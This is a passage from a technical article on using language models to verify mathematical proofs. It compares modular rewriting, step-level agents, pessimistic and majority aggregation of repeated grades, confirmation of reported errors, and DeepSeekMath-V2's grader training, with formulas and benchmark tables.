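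GPT-5 rejected nearly 94% of the flawed solutions but located the first error in only 68%. In another 26%, it rightly rejected the solution but flagged the wrong step, either a correct one before the first error or a later one. Anyone using its report to repair those proofs would start in the wrong place.

GPT-5 accepted 94.4% of correct steps, so the formula predicts that it would accept about 58% of correct solutions with 9.3 independent steps. It accepted 86%, probably partly because a single call labelled all the steps, so the judgements were not independent. Many false alarms may also have fallen on correct steps in flawed solutions, where they could not cause a false rejection. The formula is more likely to hold when a separate call judges each step.

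Pandit and colleagues also tested process reward models, which are trained to score individual reasoning steps, and found that they did poorly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted 89.5% of correct steps but only 55.6% of correct solutions, and it flagged 22.1% of wrong steps.

### Rewriting the proof into modules

Pseudo-formalization, a method from May 2026, is meant to give each check exactly the context it needs. A model first rewrites the proof as a set of self-contained modules, like the lemmas with explicit assumptions in a Lean proof. The modules are written in ordinary mathematical prose, so they can use results that no formal library contains.

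In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, a module consists of premises $P_i$, a conclusion $c_i$ and an argument for that conclusion. Modules can sit inside one another, as a lemma sits inside the proof of a proposition, and an inner module inherits the premises of the modules around it. If $A_i$ is the set of modules that enclose module $i$, its argument may use the premises

$$P_i \cup \bigcup_{j \in A_i} P_j.$$

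A module may use the conclusions of other modules, but these dependencies must not be circular. If every module is valid assuming the results it uses are true, then the whole proof is valid.

For candidate B, one module would have these parts:

- **Premises:** Any $n+1$ different numbers from 1 to $2n$ include a pair in which one divides the other. The selection has $n+2$ numbers from 1 to $2n+2$ and contains both $2n+1$ and $2n+2$, but not $n+1$.
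- **Conclusion:** One number in the selection divides another.
- **Argument:** Apply the first premise to the other $n$ numbers.

The mismatch between $n+1$ and $n$ is now explicit. For candidate C, one module would cover selections containing at most one of the two largest numbers, and a final module would have to derive the full theorem from it. The final module fails because the only module it relies on has a narrower premise than the theorem.

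The grader works in four stages, each using the same model:

1. **Rewriting.** The model divides the proof into a theorem, propositions and lemmas. It must keep the original argument and may not repair, strengthen or add to it.
2. **Checking the rewrite.** A separate call compares each module with the original proof. If it finds a discrepancy, the model rewrites the proof again, for up to three attempts in all.
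3. **Checking the modules.** One call judges each module. It treats the results that the module uses as true, but must confirm that their conditions are met. It labels each objection as a genuine gap, an acceptable omission or a mistake that is easy to repair.
4. **Calibration.** A final call reads the original proof and all the objections. It dismisses trivial ones and those that the rewriting caused, adds any errors the earlier checks missed, and gives the verdict.

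Because of the last stage, an objection to one module does not automatically fail the proof. This relaxes the all-steps rule that caused many false rejections in the ProofBench test.

For example, one solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO proves that a set $S$ cannot contain both $d$ and $-d$. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero elements of $S$ have the same sign, which is a stronger claim. The set $\{1, -2\}$ satisfies the first statement but not the second. The rewrite put the earlier result beside the lemma, and the module check caught that the claim had changed.

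A theorem also motivates the method. If every module is short and the nesting is shallow, the amount of text the model must read in each call has a fixed limit, however long the proof is. Models tend to do worse as their input grows, so this limit should help, but the theorem covers only input length, not how accurately the model judges the text. On Hard2Verify, as the proofs grew, the module checks stayed about the same length.

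#### Comparison with simpler checks

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* compares the full method with several simpler versions on Hard2Verify, using GPT-5.4 mini. The baseline labels all the original steps in a single call. Results are pooled over up to eight runs, and a step counts as wrong if any run flags it. In the table, recall is the share of wrong steps flagged.

| Version | Result |
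|---|---|
| Full method | Better trade-off between precision and recall than the baseline |
| No check of the rewrite | Slightly worse than the full method, at about a quarter less cost |
| Rewritten proof, checked in one call | Better than the baseline, worse than the full method |
| No calibration | Worse than the baseline |
| One call per original step, whole proof shown | Fewer false alarms but lower recall; needs six runs, or about 56 calls, to match the recall of one baseline call |
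| One call per original step, shown alone | Worse than with the whole proof shown, in both precision and recall |

After eight runs, the full method and the baseline both found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the full method flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. It also caught a larger share of the flawed proofs, but its rejections of whole proofs were not consistently more reliable than the baseline's.

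The two versions with one call per original step show that splitting alone doesn't explain the gain, since they made about as many checks as the full method. The original solutions averaged 9.3 steps and the rewritten ones 9.9 modules. Hiding the rest of the proof made the results worse, so context clearly matters. With four runs, the version that hid it had precision and recall between 61% and 73%.

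The version that showed the whole proof objected less often than the baseline, whereas Mahdavi and colleagues found that step-level checking made their grader much stricter. Differences in models and prompts may account for this, and Hard2Verify's rule about inherited errors may also contribute. A call that checks one step may accept it as valid given the previous ones, even though the annotators marked it wrong only because of an earlier mistake. This lowers recall for steps but doesn't necessarily change the verdict on the proof.

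Calibration is essential to the method, but it makes the comparison with the baseline harder to interpret. The calibrator rereads the original proof and regrades every step, so the full method includes a second check of the whole proof that the baseline lacks. None of the simpler versions adds a calibrator to the baseline, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain would remain if both had one.

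The method also needs more calls than the baseline, which uses one. With about 10 modules, each run takes more than 20 calls: about 10 to check the rewrite, 10 to check the modules, and the rest for rewriting and calibration.

#### Research papers

The method has a larger advantage on long proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* introduces a test set of 100 mathematics papers whose authors later corrected an error, with 109 known errors in total. The grader gets the uncorrected paper and must locate the errors. The modular method found more of them than a single reading did, and raised fewer objections that matched no known error. In a test on 35 papers, it also did better than a single reading with all three sizes of GPT-5.4.

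Even so, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs. Some of their unmatched objections may have been real errors that the authors never mentioned, so the measured precision may understate the true precision. The scoring also checks only the location of the error, so a grader gets credit for naming the right lemma even if its objection is wrong.

A third test also requires the grader to give the right reason. It uses solutions from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set AI systems problems from their own research and experts review the answers. The reviewers identified 24 errors in 13 of the test's 16 proofs. Using GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, one run of the modular method found 66% of the errors with 77% precision, while the baseline found 54% with 76% precision. Further runs raised the modular method's share to 71% but barely changed the baseline's.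 The gap after one run is about three errors, so this evidence is encouraging but weak.

### Writing out each step of a research proof

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (June 2026) has an agent try to write out each step in full detail instead of looking for a flaw. The agent must use the same route and reach the same conclusion. If it can't, the step may contain a gap.

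For each step, the agent lists what the argument uses under three headings: statements from the proof itself, results from outside it, and routine facts such as arithmetic. It must support every outside result with a proof or a precise source and explain why the result applies. It can search the internet for sources, but it may not replace the original argument with a different one.

Every step starts as "open". The agent marks it "verified" once the detailed version is complete and every outside result has support. It marks a step "flawed" only if it can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference. If the agent can't prove a difficult claim, the step stays open. The agent can also split a step that combines several inferences.

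A reported flaw goes through a confirmation phase before it counts. Given a new prompt, the agent examines the relevant definitions, conditions and nearby lemmas, and decides whether the original inference is invalid. If the objection is only about wording or an unstated convention, the step becomes open again. If the agent confirms the flaw, it rejects the proof.

Confirming objections only partly protects a correct proof from rejection. The agent accepts a proof only when every step is verified, so it must still verify a step that is reopened after an objection fails confirmation. If five consecutive attempts neither verify nor split a step, the agent rejects the proof.

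The test ran each grader three times on 21 proofs of First Proof problems, 11 valid and 10 invalid. A grader got credit for rejecting a proof only if it also identified a step that was wrong. The sentence-by-sentence grader used the same underlying model as the agent but did not have to list and support what each step relied on. The table shows the average number of correct results.

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total correct (of 21) |
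|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct prompt | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof with strict instructions | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Step-level agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Both graders that checked the proof in small pieces did better than the two that judged it as a whole. The agent's extra rules did not improve the total, because the agent caught one more invalid proof than the sentence-by-sentence grader but also rejected one more valid one. That could be preferable if accepting an invalid proof is worse than rejecting a valid one, but a difference of one proof in each direction is too small to establish that the two graders really differ.

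The extra rules do plausibly help on one proof, written by the research agent Aletheia, which all three simpler graders accepted. The proof claims that, in general, a two-sheeted covering of a space has twice the compactly supported Euler characteristic of the space itself. This claim sounds standard but is false for the infinite spaces in the proof. The step that applies it would be valid if the claim were true, so checking that inference alone reveals no error. The extra rules require the grading agent to find support for the claim itself, and none exists.

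The same strictness caused the three false rejections. One valid proof assumed that a group was linear, meaning that its elements can be represented as matrices. Specialists take this for granted, but it doesn't follow from the general definition, so the agent rejected the proof. It accepted the proof once it had the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions. The other two proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated conditions allow these entries to be zero, but in practice experts assume they are positive.

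The result may also depend on the test set. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly from a single prompt that asked it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* suggests that Gemini may have been trained on public discussions of these problems. The other models could have had the same advantage, although the study discarded runs whose logs showed direct exposure to First Proof material. Gemini may instead have been good enough to grade these proofs in one call without that advantage. Testing both methods on new, unpublished proofs would help to show which explanation is right.

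## Combining repeated grades

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so when it is used as a grader it can accept a proof on one run and reject it on the next. Grading a proof several times requires a rule for combining the results into one grade. The rule can matter more than the number of runs, because some rules only smooth out random variation while others make the grader much stricter.

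### Five rules

- The mean adds up the scores and divides by the number of runs.
- The median is the middle score when the scores are in order.
- A majority vote picks the most common score or verdict.
- The minimum picks the lowest score.
- Pessimistic aggregation rejects a proof if any run reports an error. It is the minimum applied to yes-or-no verdicts.

Suppose a grader marks two of the induction proofs from the running example five times each. Candidate A is valid, but one run flags its terse wording as a flaw. Candidate B applies the induction hypothesis to too few numbers, and only two runs flag the error.

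| Candidate | Scores | Mean | Median | Most common | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (valid) | 7, 7, 7, 7, 3 | 6.2 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| B (flawed) | 7, 7, 7, 3, 2 | 5.2 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

With a pass mark of 6, the median and the majority vote accept both proofs, and the minimum rejects both. The mean gets both right, but B would have averaged 6 and passed if one more run had missed its error and given it a 7 instead of the 3.

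### What independent checks would achieve

Let $q$ be the probability that one check misses the error in a flawed proof, and $f$ the probability that it wrongly rejects a correct one. Suppose $n$ checks make their mistakes independently. Under pessimistic aggregation, a flawed proof passes only if every check misses the error, and a correct proof passes only if no check objects. The probabilities multiply, so

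$$\text{false acceptance} = q^n, \qquad \text{false rejection} = 1-(1-f)^n.$$

With $q = 60\%$ and $f = 5\%$, five checks cut false acceptance from 60% to 8% and raise false rejection from 5% to 23%. Ten checks would cut false acceptance to 0.6% but reject 40% of correct proofs. Most of the reduction in false acceptance comes from the first few checks, while false rejection keeps rising as more are added.

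A more general rule rejects a proof when at least $t$ of the $n$ checks object. If one check finds the error with probability $d = 1-q$, the chance of rejecting a flawed proof is

$$\sum_{k=t}^{n}\binom{n}{k}d^k(1-d)^{n-k}.$$

Replacing $d$ with $f$ gives the chance of rejecting a correct proof. Pessimistic aggregation sets $t=1$, and a majority vote over five checks sets $t=3$. The table uses the same values of $q$ and $f$ as before.

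| Rule | Flawed proofs rejected | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 40% | 5% |
| At least 1 objection in 5 | 92% | 23% |
| At least 2 objections in 5 | 66% | 2% |
| At least 3 objections in 5 (majority) | 32% | 0.1% |

The majority vote catches fewer flawed proofs than a single check does. As the number of checks grows, the share that object approaches $d$, so if $d$ is below one half, a majority of objections becomes less likely. A majority vote over fifteen checks would reject only 21% of the flawed proofs.

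Voting helps if $d$ is above one half. A majority vote in effect gives each proof the verdict the grader would give it most often. This removes occasional errors, but if the grader usually misjudges a proof, the vote will almost certainly misjudge it too.

### Pessimistic verification

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, argue that missed errors are the main weakness of current graders. In their tests, strong and weak models accepted similar shares of correct proofs but differed widely in error recall. They reject a proof as soon as any check finds a flaw, and they compare three ways of arranging the checks:

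- Simple verification gives the whole proof to the model $n$ times with the same prompt.
- Vertical verification cuts the proof into chunks of at most $k$ lines and runs one check on each chunk.
- Progressive verification starts with one check of the whole proof, then checks each half, then each quarter, and so on for up to $n$ rounds. It stops splitting when the pieces reach a minimum length of $k$ lines.

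Progressive verification with $n$ rounds needs at most $1+2+4+\cdots+2^{n-1} = 2^n-1$ checks, so three rounds need up to seven. A proof that fails one round does not enter the next, so a proof with an obvious error takes only one check, and only proofs that pass the earlier rounds get a closer reading.

The prompt for checking a chunk includes the full problem and the full proof, with an instruction to look for errors only in that chunk. Both this prompt and the one for whole proofs include an instruction not to penalize small, easily fixed slips.

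As in step-level grading, the closer reading should help catch candidate B but not candidate C, which leaves out the hard case of the induction. The prompt for whole proofs, unlike the one for chunks, includes a question about whether the solution derives the required conclusion. The first check in progressive verification covers the whole proof, so it may be the best chance of catching C, and vertical verification has no such check.

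Vertical verification improved as the chunks got smaller, but its results varied more between test sets than those of the other two variants. It also uses as much computation on proofs with obvious errors as on proofs with subtle ones. Progressive verification was the most efficient overall. With GPT-5-mini, whose reasoning effort is adjustable, extra computation helped more when used for simple or progressive verification than for one longer chain of reasoning.

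The table shows the costs for two 2025 models. The token counts are per proof and combine output with input, weighted by price.

| Model | Method | Balanced F1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | One check | 0.78 | 2,976 |
| GPT-5-mini | Simple, 12 checks | 0.87 | 35,676 |
| GPT-5-mini | Progressive, up to 7 checks | 0.85 | 7,147 |
| Qwen3-30B | One check | 0.52 | 3,089 |
| Qwen3-30B | Simple, 12 checks | 0.77 | 40,667 |
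| Qwen3-30B | Progressive, up to 7 checks | 0.79 | 11,680 |

For GPT-5-mini, progressive verification achieved most of the improvement of twelve full checks with a fifth of the tokens. It allows up to seven checks but used only 2.4 times as many tokens as one check, because many proofs failed early.

### Observed rates and the independent prediction

Huang and colleagues also ran GPT-5-mini on all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, counting only proofs worth the full 7 points as correct. Progressive verification with up to seven checks had an error recall of 0.816 and raised balanced F1 from 0.768 to 0.833, but it lowered acceptance of correct proofs from 0.917 to 0.850.

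Solving the formula for balanced F1 ($B$) for error recall ($e$) gives the figure for a single check, with $a$ again standing for acceptance of correct proofs:

$$e=\frac{aB}{2a-B}=\frac{0.917\times0.768}{2\times0.917-0.768}\approx0.66.$$

Progressive verification therefore caught about 15 or 16 more of every 100 flawed proofs and rejected about 7 more of every 100 correct ones. This reduces the total number of mistakes unless more than about 70% of the proofs are correct. If 5% were correct and the rates stayed the same, precision would rise from about 12% to 20%.

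Seven independent checks would have had a much larger effect in both directions:

| | One check | Progressive, observed | Seven independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct proofs | 91.7% | 85.0% | $0.917^7$ = 55% |
| Error recall | 66% | 81.6% | $1-0.34^7$ = more than 99.9% |

The gap arises partly because the seven checks cover different text. An error confined to one line falls within the whole proof, one half and one quarter, so only three of the seven checks are likely to find it. But the prediction for three checks, assuming independence, is still 96%, so the division into segments can't explain the whole difference. Segmentation also helps explain why so few correct proofs were rejected, since a quarter of a proof contains less that could be wrongly flagged than the whole.

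The other reason is that the checks share errors. If a false claim resembles a standard result, the model is likely to accept it on every reading. A terse but valid step may draw the same objection each time, but the later objections do no further harm because the first one already fails the proof. The instruction to forgive small slips may also cause shared errors, because this test counts a proof worth 6 points as flawed, while every check may follow the prompt and pass it.

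A simple model of shared errors fits these results well. Suppose each flawed proof has its own probability of getting past a check, with an average of $q$. The correlation $\rho$ measures how much these probabilities vary. At $\rho=0$, all flawed proofs are equally easy to catch, and at $\rho=1$, each is either always caught or never caught. If the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions between 0 and 1, the chance that all $n$ checks miss the error is

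$$\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{qs+i}{s+i}, \qquad s=\frac{1}{\rho}-1.$$

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses the same distribution to correct predictions for majority votes by general-purpose graders. With $\rho=0.7$ and seven checks, the formula gives GPT-5-mini an error recall of 81%, and the matching calculation for correct proofs gives an acceptance rate of 85%. Both are within a percentage point of what Huang and colleagues observed. However, 0.7 is a fitted value that combines the effects of shared errors and of the different segments.

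Under the same model, a majority vote over seven checks would raise error recall only from 66% to 67%, because the grader catches most flawed proofs either nearly every time or almost never. If all flawed proofs were equally easy to catch, recall would rise to 82%. Huang and colleagues likewise found that majority voting had almost no effect on IMO-GradingBench, while simple pessimistic verification kept improving as they added checks.

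### Mixing different models

Using several models might make the errors more independent, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of general-purpose graders gave only about as much information as two or three independent votes. The panel did not meaningfully beat its best member, and adding models beyond the fifth brought almost no benefit.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open models, whose votes were worth 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. A standard formula for averages shows why adding more graders stops helping. If any two graders' errors have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ of them are worth

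$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent graders. With $\rho=0.2$, ten graders are worth 3.6 and a hundred are worth 4.8. No number of them would be worth more than 5.

These two studies did not test proofs, but Mahdavi and colleagues found much the same with proofs in *Scaling Generative Verifiers* (2025). They averaged the verdicts of different models to pick the best of eight proofs, and only one mixture beat the best single model. That mixture included a small model trained on proofs from the same collection as the test, so its advantage may not carry over to other proofs.

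Repeating the same grader has similar limits. In the same paper, GPT-5 wrongly accepted 7 of 48 flawed proofs, and a majority vote over five gradings did no better. The simpler graders in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* also repeated some of their false acceptances and false rejections. A majority vote would have kept both kinds of error, and a pessimistic rule would have kept the false rejections.

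Still, Mahdavi and colleagues found that the model often noticed a proof's mistake in at least one of its gradings. They then had it compare several gradings of the same proof and choose the best one. On their 204 competition proofs, this raised GPT-OSS-120B's precision from 46% to 54% and lowered its acceptance of correct proofs from 99% to 91%. For every 100 correct proofs in the set, it accepted about 76 flawed ones instead of 115. Majority voting had therefore discarded useful information from the minority of gradings that objected.

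### Solving problems with a pessimistic grader

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the stricter grader leads to better proofs. In their system, a model writes a proof, the grader looks for errors, and the model revises the proof. They ran it with Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the six problems of the 2025 IMO and marked the final proofs by hand. The table shows the points for each problem.

| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total (of 42) | Tokens |
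|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 13 | 129,000 |
| Simple, 12 checks | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Progressive, up to 15 checks | 6 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 22 | 985,000 |

Progressive verification scored 5 points more than simple verification and used 25% fewer tokens, but it used almost eight times as many tokens as a direct answer. Four of those 5 points came from Problem 1. There were only six problems, with one reported score for each, so chance could easily explain a difference of that size.

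The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism either, because both systems with a grader could revise their proofs, while the direct answer was given without revision. A comparison with a system that used one check or a majority vote would show how much the pessimistic rule contributed.

The zeros on Problems 2 and 6 also suggest a limit of repeated grading. The token counts cover work up to the point where the grader accepts a proof, so the grader apparently accepted zero-scoring proofs of both problems despite the repeated checks. The same model wrote and checked the proofs, so it may have repeated its own misunderstanding.

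In a second test, Huang and colleagues ran each setting three times on 12 harder problems with known final answers. Accuracy improved over successive revisions with both kinds of verification, and progressive verification again needed fewer tokens. However, the system sometimes changed a correct solution into a wrong one, which is another harm caused by false objections.

### Averaging scores

Repeated grading can reduce random variation in scores from 0 to 7 without making the grader stricter. In 2025, Ma and colleagues ran o3 five times on ProofBench, giving it a reference solution and a marking scheme. The table compares a typical single run with three ways of combining all five. Root mean squared error gives large misses more weight than mean absolute error does.

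| | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | Within one point of the expert | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run (average) | 0.98 | 1.27 | 75.5% | 0.51 |
| Mean of five | 0.94 | 1.17 | 69.7% | 0.58 |
| Median of five | 0.93 | 1.19 | 77.7% | 0.54 |
| Majority of five | 0.93 | 1.19 | 75.6% | 0.52 |

The mean was best at ranking proofs and avoiding large errors, probably because it preserves small differences between proofs. It did worse than a single run at coming within one point of the expert's grade. This may be because the mean can be a fraction. If the expert gives 2, a mean of 3.2 counts as a miss, while a median of 3 does not. Ma and colleagues use the median in their finished grader.

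All these gains are small. When grades are averaged, one part of the squared error stays the same and the other is divided by the number of runs. Comparing the single run with the mean of five suggests that random variation makes up only about 18% of o3's squared error. Even unlimited runs would reduce the root mean squared error only to about 1.14. Averaging also can't correct a grader that is consistently too generous, because the bias of the mean is the average bias of the runs.

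More grading runs may be worthwhile when a system must choose among several proofs, because small differences in the average grade can decide which one it picks. Mahdavi and colleagues found that selection improved up to about 32 gradings per proof and then levelled off.

### Arguing for each possible score

Majority voting also helped only a little on Trojan-Bench, a set of 48 solutions with planted errors from Ospanov and colleagues. When graders had the reference solution and the marking scheme, voting over 16 gradings raised their kappa by about 5% on average relative to a single grading. The randomness setting was low, which left less variation for voting to remove.

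Voting barely changed Gemini 3 Pro Preview's kappa, which was 0.449 for one grading and 0.454 for the vote. Its 16 gradings agreed on 38 of the 48 solutions. All 16 gave 7 points to one solution worth 5, because the model treated an algebraic error as a typo.

Ospanov and colleagues designed MABGrader to force more variety. Its name comes from the multi-armed bandit, the mathematical problem of deciding which of several slot machines to play when their payouts are unknown. Here, each possible score is a machine:

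1. For each score from 0 to 7, the model writes an argument that the proof deserves that score.
2. In a separate role, the same model rates how fair an argument is from 1 to 5, and the program converts the rating to a number between 0 and 1.
3. After rating every argument once, the program repeatedly chooses which one to have rated again.
4. After 16 ratings in all, it returns the best-rated score, and a tie goes to the lower one.

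To choose the next argument, the program calculates for each score $g$

$$\hat{\mu}_g+c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}}$$

and picks the largest. Here $\hat{\mu}_g$ is the average rating so far, $N_g$ is the number of ratings that argument has received, and $t$ is the current round. The second term favours arguments with few ratings, and the constant $c$ sets how strongly. Most of the later ratings therefore go to scores that look promising or uncertain.

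The table compares MABGrader with the best majority vote among three prompts, also over 16 gradings.

| Model | Kappa, majority | Kappa, MABGrader | Bias, majority | Bias, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.35 | +2.15 | +0.20 |

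The three models that had scored proofs too high improved, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had scored them too low, did not. This suggests that MABGrader works partly by lowering inflated scores. Arguing for a low score makes the model look for reasons to deduct marks, and the tie rule also pushes scores down. For the algebraic error, the arguments for 5 and 7 received equally high ratings, and only the tie rule produced the correct score of 5.

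In a further test with Qwen3.5-27B, rating every argument five times, for 40 ratings in all, gave a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.57 for the bandit with 16 ratings. Nearly all the improvement therefore seems to come from the arguments, and the bandit mainly saves computation.

The results may be somewhat optimistic because Ospanov and colleagues chose $c=0.25$ using the same 48 solutions. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the other values of $c$ they tried gave a kappa between 0.61 and 0.64, slightly below the majority vote's.

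MABGrader's arguments and ratings also depend on a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't grade a proof of an unsolved problem. The results on Trojan-Bench don't show how it would grade a correct proof that takes a different route from the reference solution, such as candidate A.

### Choosing a rule

Averaging works well when a grader's scores vary from run to run but are about right overall. The median is a good choice for reporting a score, and the mean for ranking proofs. A few runs are enough for most purposes. If the scores are consistent across runs but differ from those of human markers, changing the prompt or the model should help more than adding runs.

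Pessimistic aggregation suits a grader that misses many errors but rarely objects to correct proofs, especially when most of the proofs are flawed. It is already common in demanding work. DeepSeekMath-V2 checks each candidate proof 64 times and gives particular weight to negative verdicts. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system for research mathematics, lets one concrete fatal defect outweigh any number of general approvals. That rule depends on the content of an objection rather than the number of checks that raise it, so a vague complaint need not lead to a proof's rejection.

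A pessimistic grader also has to distinguish an objection from a technical failure. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), a software error stopped one of three graders from responding, and the system recorded this as a rejection. The other two had found real flaws, so the error did no harm. But if 1% of calls failed, a rule that required 12 approvals would reject 11% of correct proofs because of failed calls alone. The program should repeat a failed call instead of counting it as a vote.

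When pessimistic grading rejects too many correct proofs, a developer can require two or more objections. In the earlier example, where one check catches 40% of flawed proofs and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones, an objection is eight times as likely for a flawed proof as for a correct one. If half of the proofs are flawed, a proof that receives one objection in five independent checks has a 56% chance of being flawed, because the four approvals nearly cancel out the objection. Two objections raise the chance to 94%, so two would be a sensible threshold.

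The right threshold depends on what share of the proofs are flawed. If 95% are, a proof that draws one objection in five checks has a 96% chance of being flawed, so it makes sense to reject it. Even a proof that passes all five checks has a 66% chance of being flawed. Errors shared between checks make both objections and approvals less informative than these figures suggest, so the threshold should be chosen by testing on labelled proofs.

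*Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 models vote on answers to a task other than proofs. Rejecting an answer when at least four models objected caught 30.9% of the bad answers, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the good ones. Both rules accepted most of the bad answers.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports how many flawed proofs GPT-OSS-120B can catch while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of correct ones. On two of three test sets, a single check exceeded that limit, so the grader could meet it only by accepting every proof. With 16 checks, it stayed within the limit and caught 38% of the flawed proofs on one set and 36% on the other. On the third set, Hard2Verify, the share caught rose from 54% to 69%. Repeated checks help because a developer can choose how many must find an error before the grader rejects a proof. But each set has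 only 35 to 50 correct proofs, so the limit allows only one or two false rejections, and a threshold chosen this way could easily shift on new proofs.

Proofs with exactly one objection are the most useful for setting a rejection threshold, because only their grades would change if the grader required two objections instead of one. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) accepts a proof only if all eight reviews find no error, and has human experts examine a separate sample of proofs that passed seven of the eight. If most of those proofs are correct, the grader should require two objections to reject a proof. If most are flawed, one is enough.

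## Having a reported error confirmed before it counts

Pessimistic aggregation rejects many correct proofs because a single mistaken objection is enough to fail a proof. Requiring two objections rejects fewer correct proofs but accepts flawed ones whose error only one check found. With a confirmation stage, when a check reports an error, a second call is given the problem, the proof and the report. The objection counts only if the second call confirms that the error is real.

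Confirming an error should be easier than finding it. To find the flaw in candidate B, a grader has to notice partway through an induction that the proof applies a hypothesis about $n+1$ numbers to only $n$. To confirm it, the second call only has to check one sentence and count the numbers the hypothesis is applied to. If a pedantic check fails candidate A for not explaining why a divisor of $n+1$ also divides $2n+2$, the second call can give the reason in one line and dismiss the objection.

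### How much confirmation could save

Suppose, as in the previous section, that one check finds the error in a flawed proof 40% of the time and wrongly objects to a correct proof 5% of the time. Suppose also that the confirming call upholds 90% of true objections and 20% of mistaken ones. A check followed by confirmation then rejects a flawed proof 36% of the time ($0.4 \times 0.9$) and a correct one 1% of the time ($0.05 \times 0.2$). If all mistakes are independent, $n$ such checks reject

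$$1-(1-0.36)^n \text{ of flawed proofs} \quad\text{and}\quad 1-(1-0.01)^n \text{ of correct ones.}$$

| Rule | Flawed proofs rejected | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 checks, any objection | 92% | 23% |
| 5 checks, at least two objections | 66% | 2% |
| 5 checks, any confirmed objection | 89% | 5% |
| 5 checks, any objection upheld by two of three confirming calls | 91% | 3% |
| 10 checks, any confirmed objection | 99% | 10% |

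Five checks without confirmation reject about 226 of 1,000 correct proofs, and confirmation prevents about 177 of those rejections. On 1,000 flawed proofs, the five checks raise about 2,000 true objections, and confirmation discards 200 of them. Only about 30 more flawed proofs pass, because most proofs that lose a true objection still have another that is confirmed.

Confirming a reported error works much better here than requiring two checks to report one, because a second check has to find the error unaided, while a confirming call is given its reported location. Confirmation also takes little extra compute, since it needs a call only when a check reports an error. But it can only remove error reports, so it can't catch a flawed proof that passed every check.

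The confirming call also has to judge how much a fault matters. Kong and colleagues examined 95 correct proofs that GPT-5.5 had rejected, and attributed 94 of the rejections to excessive strictness. The model often treated conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation as substantive errors. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* reports the same problem with notation. Such omissions do exist, so a call that checks only whether the reported fault exists would uphold the objection. Checking whether the fault can be repaired risks the opposite mistake, accepting a flawed proof. Candidate B can be repaired by turning it into candidate A, but B as written is still flawed.

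### DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, use confirmation both to train a grader and to label new proofs for it. The grader sees no reference solution. It applies one general rubric to every problem, with three scores:

- 1 for a complete proof with every step justified
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap

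A proof that cites a result from a paper must still include a proof of that result. The grader writes an analysis of the proof's problems and then gives the score.

#### Training the grader

The first training set came from 17,503 olympiad-style problems. A DeepSeek model wrote and repeatedly revised proofs, and experts scored a sample of them. In reinforcement learning, the grader's reward depended on how close its score $s'$ was to the expert's score $s$:

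$$R_{\text{score}} = 1-|s'-s|.$$

A second factor, $R_{\text{format}}$, is 1 if the answer follows the required format and 0 otherwise.

This reward ignores the grader's reasons, so a grader that gives a flawed proof 0 earns full reward even if the error it reports does not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, which they call a meta-verifier, to assess the grader's analyses. Experts rated a set of analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, and the second model earned more reward the closer its rating came to theirs.

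Its instructions tell it not to solve the problem or grade the proof. It rates an analysis 0 if all the reported defects are mistaken, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if all are real. The 1 becomes 0.5 if the analysis contains errors of expression or a score that doesn't fit the defects. An analysis that reports no defects passes the main test even when the proof is obviously wrong.

That last rule would be dangerous on its own, but the grader's new reward multiplies the rating by the earlier factors:

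$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Here are three possible analyses of candidate B, if the experts gave it 0 and the format is right:

| Analysis | Score given | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that the hypothesis needs $n+1$ numbers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents an error in the base case | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds nothing wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

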